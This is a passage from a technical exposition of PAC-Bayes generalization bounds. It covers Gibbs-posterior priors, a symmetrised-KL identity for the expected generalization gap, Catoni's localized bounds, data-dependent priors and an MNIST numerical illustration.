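Lever, Laviolette and Shawe-Taylor (2010), in *Distribution-Dependent PAC-Bayes Priors*, studied priors that depend on the unknown distribution. For a Gibbs posterior, their method bounds the divergence from φ_β without comparing ρ with an empirical prior. The posterior and φ_β have the same inverse temperature here, so the logarithm of their density ratio is β(T − T_n) plus a constant. Averaging it under each distribution and subtracting removes the constant:

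KL(Π_n‖φ_β) + KL(φ_β‖Π_n) = β[ ∫(T − T_n) dΠ_n + ∫(T_n − T) dφ_β ].

We can drop the second divergence, which is never negative. A PAC-Bayes bound with φ_β as the prior controls the first integral in terms of KL(Π_n‖φ_β), and concentration for a fixed distribution controls the second. The divergence then appears on both sides of a quadratic inequality. Solving it and inserting the solution into the Seeger–Maurer bound gives, for a loss in [0,1] and with probability at least 1 − δ,

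kl(∫T_n dΠ_n ‖ ∫T dΠ_n) ≤ [ℓ + β²/(2n) + β√(2ℓ/n)]/n, with ℓ = log(4√n/δ).

The right-hand side contains neither the number of parameters nor the original prior. At n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 and β = √n = 100, Pinsker's inequality gives a margin of 0.026 for any model. But such a small β gives the data little weight, which may leave the posterior with a high empirical risk. At β = n the right-hand side exceeds 1/2, and the margin is 0.52. Since the right-hand side doesn't depend on the labels, it is the same for a network that learns as for one that memorises noise.

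### An exact formula for the expected gap

The last integral in the identity for the two divergences has expectation zero, because T_n(θ) has mean T(θ) for every θ and φ_β does not depend on the sample. The expected gap between population and empirical risk under the Gibbs posterior therefore equals the expected sum of the two divergences, divided by β.

Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, prove an identity of this kind with the mean posterior Π̄ = E[Π_n] as the reference:

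E∫(T − T_n) dΠ_n = (1/β) E[ KL(Π_n‖Π̄) + KL(Π̄‖Π_n) ].

They call the expectation on the right the symmetrised KL information between the sample and the parameter. Its first term is the mutual information. To prove the formula, we write log Π_n(θ) as log φ(θ) − βT_n(θ) minus the logarithm of the normalising integral. We average this once with θ drawn from the posterior of the same sample, and once with θ drawn from Π̄ independently of the sample. The prior term depends only on θ and the normalising integral only on the sample, so each has the same mean in both cases. Both therefore cancel when we subtract the averages, leaving only the difference between the two averages of βT_n.

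In the mean-estimation example, the mutual information is 0.35 and the reverse divergence is 0.65. They add up to 1, so the expected gap is 1/β, or 2/n. A direct calculation gives the same value. With φ_β as the reference, each of the two divergences has mean 1/2.

The formula holds without independent examples or a bounded loss, provided T(θ) denotes the mean of T_n(θ). Aminian and colleagues deduce that, for a fixed prior and β, the gap is a concave function of the sample's distribution. So if the data come from one of several domains chosen at random, the expected gap under the mixture is at least the average of the gaps in the separate domains. They suggest this as a reason training on mixed datasets can generalise poorly.

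The formula is no easier to use as a certificate than the gap itself, because both divergences involve the unknown distribution. It also leaves out the empirical risk, so a poor predictor can still have a small gap. For example, when β is close to zero, the posterior is almost the prior and the gap is almost zero, however bad the predictions are.

### Why few people compute localized bounds

In 2003 Catoni published an empirical localized bound that Alquier considers usually tighter than the ordinary linear bound. Alquier knows of no application of it to neural networks, and points out that the learner has to calibrate two parameters, β and γ, instead of one. The learner must either fix both before seeing the data or spread δ over a grid of pairs. Catoni advises practitioners to try the simplest bounds first, because the refined ones have looser constants and improve on the simple ones only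 for large samples.

In model selection, Θ may be a union of sub-models of different dimensions. Catoni shows heuristically that a Gibbs prior over the whole union typically reintroduces the factor log(β/d) that localization removes within a single model of dimension d. He therefore localizes within each sub-model but not across them, which makes the bounds longer and adds a divergence term for the choice of sub-model.

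Several simpler methods also give the learner a well-placed prior:

- A separate sample can supply the prior. Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues (2012), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors*, do this for support vector machines, and also study an "expectation prior" that needs no separate data. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) uses an additional sample to build a Gibbs prior.
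- Differential privacy, which limits how much one example can affect the choice of prior, lets the learner reuse the whole sample. If the learner draws one parameter from Π^γ and centres the prior on it, a theorem of Dziugaite and Roy from 2018 adds about 0.9 to the divergence at γ = 25, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, but 230 at γ = 1,000.
- Algorithmic stability gives a bound with Π^γ as the prior in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*. In the example with one good predictor among 1,000, the version in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* has a margin of 0.042 at γ = 25, about twice that of the localized bound.

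A rough calculation suggests that local bounds may be an overlooked way to get tighter guarantees for neural networks. We again treat the mean training errors from Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil's experiment with 8,000 MNIST images as the loss. The posterior at β = 1,000 then has a divergence of at most 235 from the original prior, and the Seeger–Maurer bound at 99% confidence is 0.19. The same posterior has a divergence of at most 35 from the Gibbs posterior at γ = 500. With that Gibbs posterior as the reference distribution and an exponent of 3,000 in the forward step, Catoni's non-linear local bound is 0.144.

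This number is not a certificate, because the networks were sampled with a cross-entropy loss, nobody has proved that the sampler converged, and the exponent was chosen after seeing the error rates. Catoni's theorem also requires γ to be below n log 2, or about 5,500 here, so at β = 64,000, the lowest temperature in that experiment, the bound would still include the divergence accumulated between γ and β. But a proper test would take little extra computing, because the calculation uses only the mean errors that the sampler already produces.
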